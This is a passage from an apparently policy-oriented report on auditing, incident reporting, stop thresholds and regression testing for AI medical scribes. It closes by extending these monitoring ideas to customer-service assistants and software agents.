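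These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, the chance of finding at least one error in 600 notes falls to about 84%, and the hospital needs to audit about 1,000 notes to get back to 95%. The auditors therefore need the transcript and enough time to read it. They should probably list the important facts in the transcript before opening the note. That method helped AI checkers find omissions, but nobody has shown that it helps human auditors.

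### Before the first note

Each AI-drafted note should carry a label that other clinicians can see and a computer can search, so that the hospital can trace every note affected by a fault.

To replay the case behind a complaint, an analyst needs the recording or transcript, the instructions the hospital gave the scribe, the unedited draft, the signed note and the model version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for another kind of medical AI, advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use. If the vendor doesn't disclose the version, the hospital should insist on version numbers in the contract or, failing that, record the date and time of every draft.

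Keeping recordings conflicts with patients' privacy. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, NHS England wants recordings and transcripts deleted once someone has verified the summary, unless there is a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring the tool. A hospital that deletes them as soon as the doctor signs will have nothing to compare a disputed note with. One compromise is to keep everything for 90 days, then delete all recordings and transcripts except those under investigation. The drafts and version numbers can stay in the patient's record. The 90-day period is a guess, and the hospital should adjust it once it knows how late complaints arrive.

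The same auditors should check 600 notes that doctors wrote without AI, using consultations recorded with patients' permission. Few hospitals seem to do this. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of scribe rollouts. Five measured time saved and clinicians' satisfaction, but none reported a structured audit of the notes.

A baseline of 600 notes is too small for comparing rates of serious errors. The hospital would need about 4,700 notes in each group to detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, by the formula used earlier for death rates. But 600 notes would easily be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of notes with any error.

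The contract matters because much of the information belongs to the vendor. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (July 2026) told hospital boards to secure the right to monitor performance and manage changes throughout the contract, including when the vendor updates the model. The hospital should also require prompt notice of faults that other customers have found. *How to Identify and Address Unsafe Conditions Associated with Health IT* (Wallace, Zimmer and colleagues, 2013) describes a record vendor that warned its customers that doctors' notes about medication in its emergency department software weren't reaching patients' charts. Hospitals may already have had reports of the missed drugs and blamed their own staff. With the vendor's notice, they could go back to those reports and look for others.

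A hospital that asks a vendor for an error rate should also ask how the vendor counted errors, which types it looked for and which it has fixed. One vendor advertised that its scribe captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but Fox and colleagues found that the vendor counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

### When to switch the scribe off

People who have invested in a project will find reasons to continue, so the hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, along with a plan for returning to the previous version. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds similar advice elsewhere but cautions that this advice isn't a validated checklist. The conditions below are therefore suggestions.

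| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A wrong note contributes to serious harm | Switches off the scribe in that clinic the same day and searches all stored notes for the same error |
| Two doctors report the same serious error within a week | Warns all users, searches stored notes and decides within a day whether to pause |
| A monthly audit of 600 notes finds seven serious errors | Investigates and adds no new sites |
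| A monthly audit finds ten serious errors | Switches off the scribe everywhere |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Adds no new sites until the scribe passes the hospital's tests again |
| Nobody has done the audit for two weeks | Adds no new sites until the audit resumes |

At a rate of 0.5%, the audit should find about three serious errors a month. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about 3% of months, and ten or more in about 0.1%, so false alarms would be rare. But the thresholds would miss many real problems. A single audit would have only a 39% chance of finding seven or more errors if the rate doubled to 1%, and a 79% chance if it tripled. The other conditions cover faults that are too dangerous to leave until the monthly count.

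An AI scribe is easier to switch off than a record system because doctors can go back to writing their own notes the same afternoon. Switching it off may become harder if clinics use the time saved to book more patients. The hospital could limit this problem by keeping the number of bookings unchanged for the first few months.

The deployer should also write down the conditions for switching the scribe back on. After the VA paused its rollout in 2023, an audit by the vendor found structural errors in 39% of the record system's clinical data dictionary, which organises the data that users see. In *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner EHR and Potential Paths Forward*, Leveson and Powell (2025) credited the VA with fixing some of the defects but objected that it had decided to resume the rollout with most of its problems unsolved. They relied partly on inspectors' reports and didn't interview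 users at the first sites, so they may have missed some repairs. A written list of what had to work before the rollout resumed would have made the disagreement easier to settle.

### The first weeks

The hospital should begin with one or two clinics. If they produce 200 notes a day, about one will contain a serious error, compared with ten a day if the whole hospital starts at once. Clinics that haven't started can serve as a comparison. A staged start is less likely to cause failures itself than it was with Finland's record system, because one clinic's notes don't depend on whether another clinic uses the scribe.

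A pilot can't replace later monitoring. The Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, but an error that occurs in one note in 10,000 would have a 47% chance of never appearing in a pilot of that size. The 31 doctors had also volunteered, and the number of notes per doctor ranged from 10 to 809. The first clinics to use the scribe should include people who didn't ask for it, because enthusiasts may use it differently and be more forgiving of its mistakes.

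Support staff should carry the same reporting form as the doctors. They should also answer one question at the end of each shift, which adds very little work: "Did you see anything today that could have put a patient at risk?"

Doctors need a report button beside the draft. An intensive care unit in Amsterdam added one to its record system and received as many adverse event reports in the first 12 weeks as in the previous 12 months. *Improving error reporting at the ICU* (Rouw and van Galen, 2015) attributes much of the gain to the button, although the unit was also working on its culture and giving staff more feedback. San Francisco's low comment rate shows that a convenient channel doesn't guarantee reports.

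The button should work before the doctor signs the note as well as after. Until the doctor signs, the error is only the scribe's, so the doctor can report it without admitting a mistake. The doctor could press the button, type a few words and carry on editing. Wallace and colleagues want reports to include the software version and the screen the user was looking at, but note that frontline staff often don't have such details. The software should therefore attach the draft, the version and the time automatically.

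An early-warning system should also notify the right people immediately. When a hospital organisation replaced its paper forms with an electronic system that did this, the share of events reported within 48 hours rose from 33.6% to 88.1%, according to *Electronic Clinical Safety Reporting System*.

A new button might draw reports away from the official incident system. *Developing the 'gripes' tool for junior doctors to report concerns* describes a simple website where junior doctors submitted 111 concerns, with IT problems the second most common category. The team judged that four should have gone to the incident system, and all four had. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are too few to be sure, so the hospital should itself copy any report of harm into the incident system.

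For the first month, the people running the rollout should meet for 15 minutes every day. The group should include a doctor and a nurse from each clinic, someone from IT and, unlike the huddles described earlier, a vendor representative.

A clinician should read every ticket and every comment from the button on the day it arrives, and decide whether the problem could hurt someone, separately from whether the software is broken. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, an AI tool in the Canvas Medical record system, linked each of 107 user comments to an investigation and an outcome. The outcomes included engineering fixes and "customer education", which was for cases where the system worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. Linking every comment to an outcome is good practice,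 but Columbus's hidden seizure drug would have fitted the "customer education" category. A separate rating for danger would have kept that problem on the urgent list.

One person should be in charge of the process, with the authority to switch the scribe off and a deputy to cover holidays. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* similarly requires a clinical safety officer and a hazard log. The person in charge should make sure everyone who reports a problem gets an answer within a few days, even if it is only that the vendor is still investigating.

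*Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design* found that ten of 16 people who had reported events had received no feedback or couldn't remember any. A midwife in *Beyond the report* had often used incident reports to suggest improvements and said, "I don’t ever recall getting any response back from that". Staff in that study were more willing to report when they could see that reporting made a difference, and they disliked generic replies. A useful reply would therefore name the change that the report led to, for example "The scribe no longer lists drugs the patient has stopped taking".

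### Once the scribe is routine

The audit should continue at 20 random notes a day after the extra support has left. Auditors can also look for errors where they are most likely to be dangerous. Fox and colleagues recommend reading the allergies and medications closely, and checking that any examination in the note took place. They also found notes that recorded plans as if someone had carried them out, such as a heart tracing that nobody had booked. Of 46 such findings, they graded 44 as critical. The hospital should count targeted checks separately from the random audit, because choosing the riskiest notes would make the error rate look too high.

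Hospitals can use edit logs to detect changes in how carefully doctors read AI drafts. In the Davis pilot, 14.9% of the notes with edit data had no edits. If that share rose to 40% over a year, either the drafts had improved or the doctors had stopped checking them, and a hospital could use the audit to find out which. The Davis team got edit data for only 960 of its 7,545 notes because of technical problems at the vendor. NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the supplier, which would reduce their reliance on vendors.

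Logs can't show every workaround for a bad tool. Once a month, someone should spend half a day in a clinic watching what happens between the consultation and the signature. The observer might see a doctor dictating a second summary after the patient leaves because the scribe tends to miss the plan. The doctor should be able to explain this without getting into trouble, and the owner should treat the workaround as a fault in the scribe.

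After every update, the hospital should play the scribe a fixed set of recorded consultations and compare the new notes with the old ones. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* recommends this kind of repeatable test. The set should include a re-enactment of every serious error the hospital has confirmed, to show whether an old fault has returned. The scribe's output varies, so the hospital should play each recording several times. A scribe that listens to audio works in real time, so 30 ten-minute consultations take five hours to play once and 50 hours to play ten times. The recordings can play unattended and on several devices at once.

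If the vendor updates the scribe without telling anyone, a weekly test on five recordings may still reveal the change.

### Cost, overload and fear

If an auditor needs ten minutes for each note, the system would take about six hours of staff time a day, or about 11 seconds for each of the 2,000 notes. Auditing 20 notes would take three hours and 20 minutes, and a daily huddle of eight people would take two hours of staff time. At San Francisco's rate there would be about 19 comments a day, which a clinician could read in 40 minutes. Investigations would add to the total, but the scribe would have to save very little time per note to make up for this. Ekstrom finds that the savings are real but vary a lot, so a hospital where the scribe saves almost no time might reasonably decide that the scribe isn't worth having.

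AI could do more of the checking. At the price Fox and colleagues paid, reviewing all 2,000 notes would cost about $1,900 a day. Their method also sends full transcripts to two AI companies, so the hospital would need data agreements with both. It would be cheaper to have an AI checker read a larger sample while clinicians focus on omissions, which AI checkers often miss.

A popular reporting button could bring in hundreds of comments a day. The owner can group those about the same fault, count them and send everyone the same reply. AI can help with the sorting, but it shouldn't discard anything. When Dai and colleagues first sorted their 467 comments automatically, the program set aside 148 as noise, although many clearly described safety problems. One prolific reporter can also skew the counts. About a sixth of the safety comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist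 wrote so many, so the owner should count commenters as well as comments.

Doctors are responsible for the notes they sign, so they may fear blame if they report an error in one. The hospital should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report themselves, though the promise can't cover deliberate falsification. *Beyond the report* found that staff also hesitated because reports weren't anonymous. The hospital can't make reports fully anonymous if it wants to replay the note, but it can show the reporter's name only to the owner and deputy.

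Edit logs and signing times show how each doctor works, so managers may want to use them in performance reviews. That would make the data unreliable, because a doctor who is warned for signing after five seconds can leave the next note open for a minute. A low edit rate also doesn't prove carelessness. In the Davis pilot, family doctors typically changed about 8% of the words, while ear, nose and throat specialists changed 34%, probably because the drafts suited some specialties better than others. The hospital should analyse the logs by clinic, look at an individual's data only when investigating a serious error, and tell staff about these rules before introducing the scribe.

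### A minimum version

A small practice has no safety office and can't produce useful statistics by itself. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* concedes that independent testing may be beyond most American health care organisations. But a practice with three doctors and 60 notes a day can still do the following:

- Name one person who can switch the scribe off, and a deputy.
- Label the AI notes and keep the unedited drafts.
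- Give staff and patients one place to report errors, and answer every report.
- Check one note in 20 against an independent version.
- Stop using the scribe if it harms a patient or repeats a serious error, until the vendor explains what happened.
- Rerun five recorded consultations every month and after any update.

Ekstrom proposes the one-in-20 check, in which doctors write or dictate a brief note of their own before reading the AI's version. This practice would write three extra notes a day and take 200 working days to check 600. In that time, the scribe might make 60 serious errors if its serious error rate were 0.5%. Ten similar practices using the same scribe could check 600 notes in 20 working days if they combined their results. Ekstrom suggests that professional societies organise such pools and train people to review the notes, which would also spare doctors from judging their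 own work.

If even this is too much, the practice should keep the named person and the one-in-20 check. Reports alone would almost certainly miss any error that the doctors don't notice.

### Customer-service assistants and software agents

Doctors can compare a note with a conversation they took part in, but a customer who asks an AI assistant about a refund usually doesn't know the right answer. Suppose an assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day and wrongly refuses a refund in 50 of them. If one customer in ten realises the mistake and one in five of those complains, the company will hear about one case a day. The other 49 will look like successes because those customers left without asking for a human.

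The company should therefore rely more on audits than on complaints. Its auditors should check random conversations against the refund policy, including ones the customer abandoned. They can also phone a few customers a day and ask what happened next, as researchers phoned clinicians about cancelled orders. The company can also run test customers with known entitlements through the system, as the hospital tests did with invented patients. These recommendations are all inferred from health care.

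Some of the people harmed never took part in the conversation. If an assistant gives a caller someone else's address, the person who lives there has no reason to contact the company until something worse happens. Automatically checking every reply for other customers' details would be more useful here than a report button.

Software agents need larger changes because they act as well as write. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, such as sending a message or changing a file, and one in 100,000 harms somebody. That is ten harmful actions a day, as many as the scribe's serious errors. A random audit of 600 actions would have only a 0.6% chance of including one, and the company would need to audit about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Software should check every action against fixed rules, and people should then review the actions that break a rule and a random sample of the rest.

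A company often can't take back a message or restore a deleted file the way a hospital can correct a wrong note, so the agent should need a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. It should also have no access to systems outside its task, and it must not be able to change its own logs. These limits somewhat reduce the speed that makes agents attractive, so a company might start with all of them and relax those that never stop a harmful action.

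Outsiders also need a way to raise the alarm. A company that runs agents should publish a contact that staff monitor day and night, and those staff must be able to stop an agent immediately. But people who haven't noticed the harm, like the Australian agency in the Medicare breach, can't report it, so the company also has to look for harm itself and tell the people affected. It should set a deadline in hours for telling them, and it should phone as well as write, because an email can go unread.
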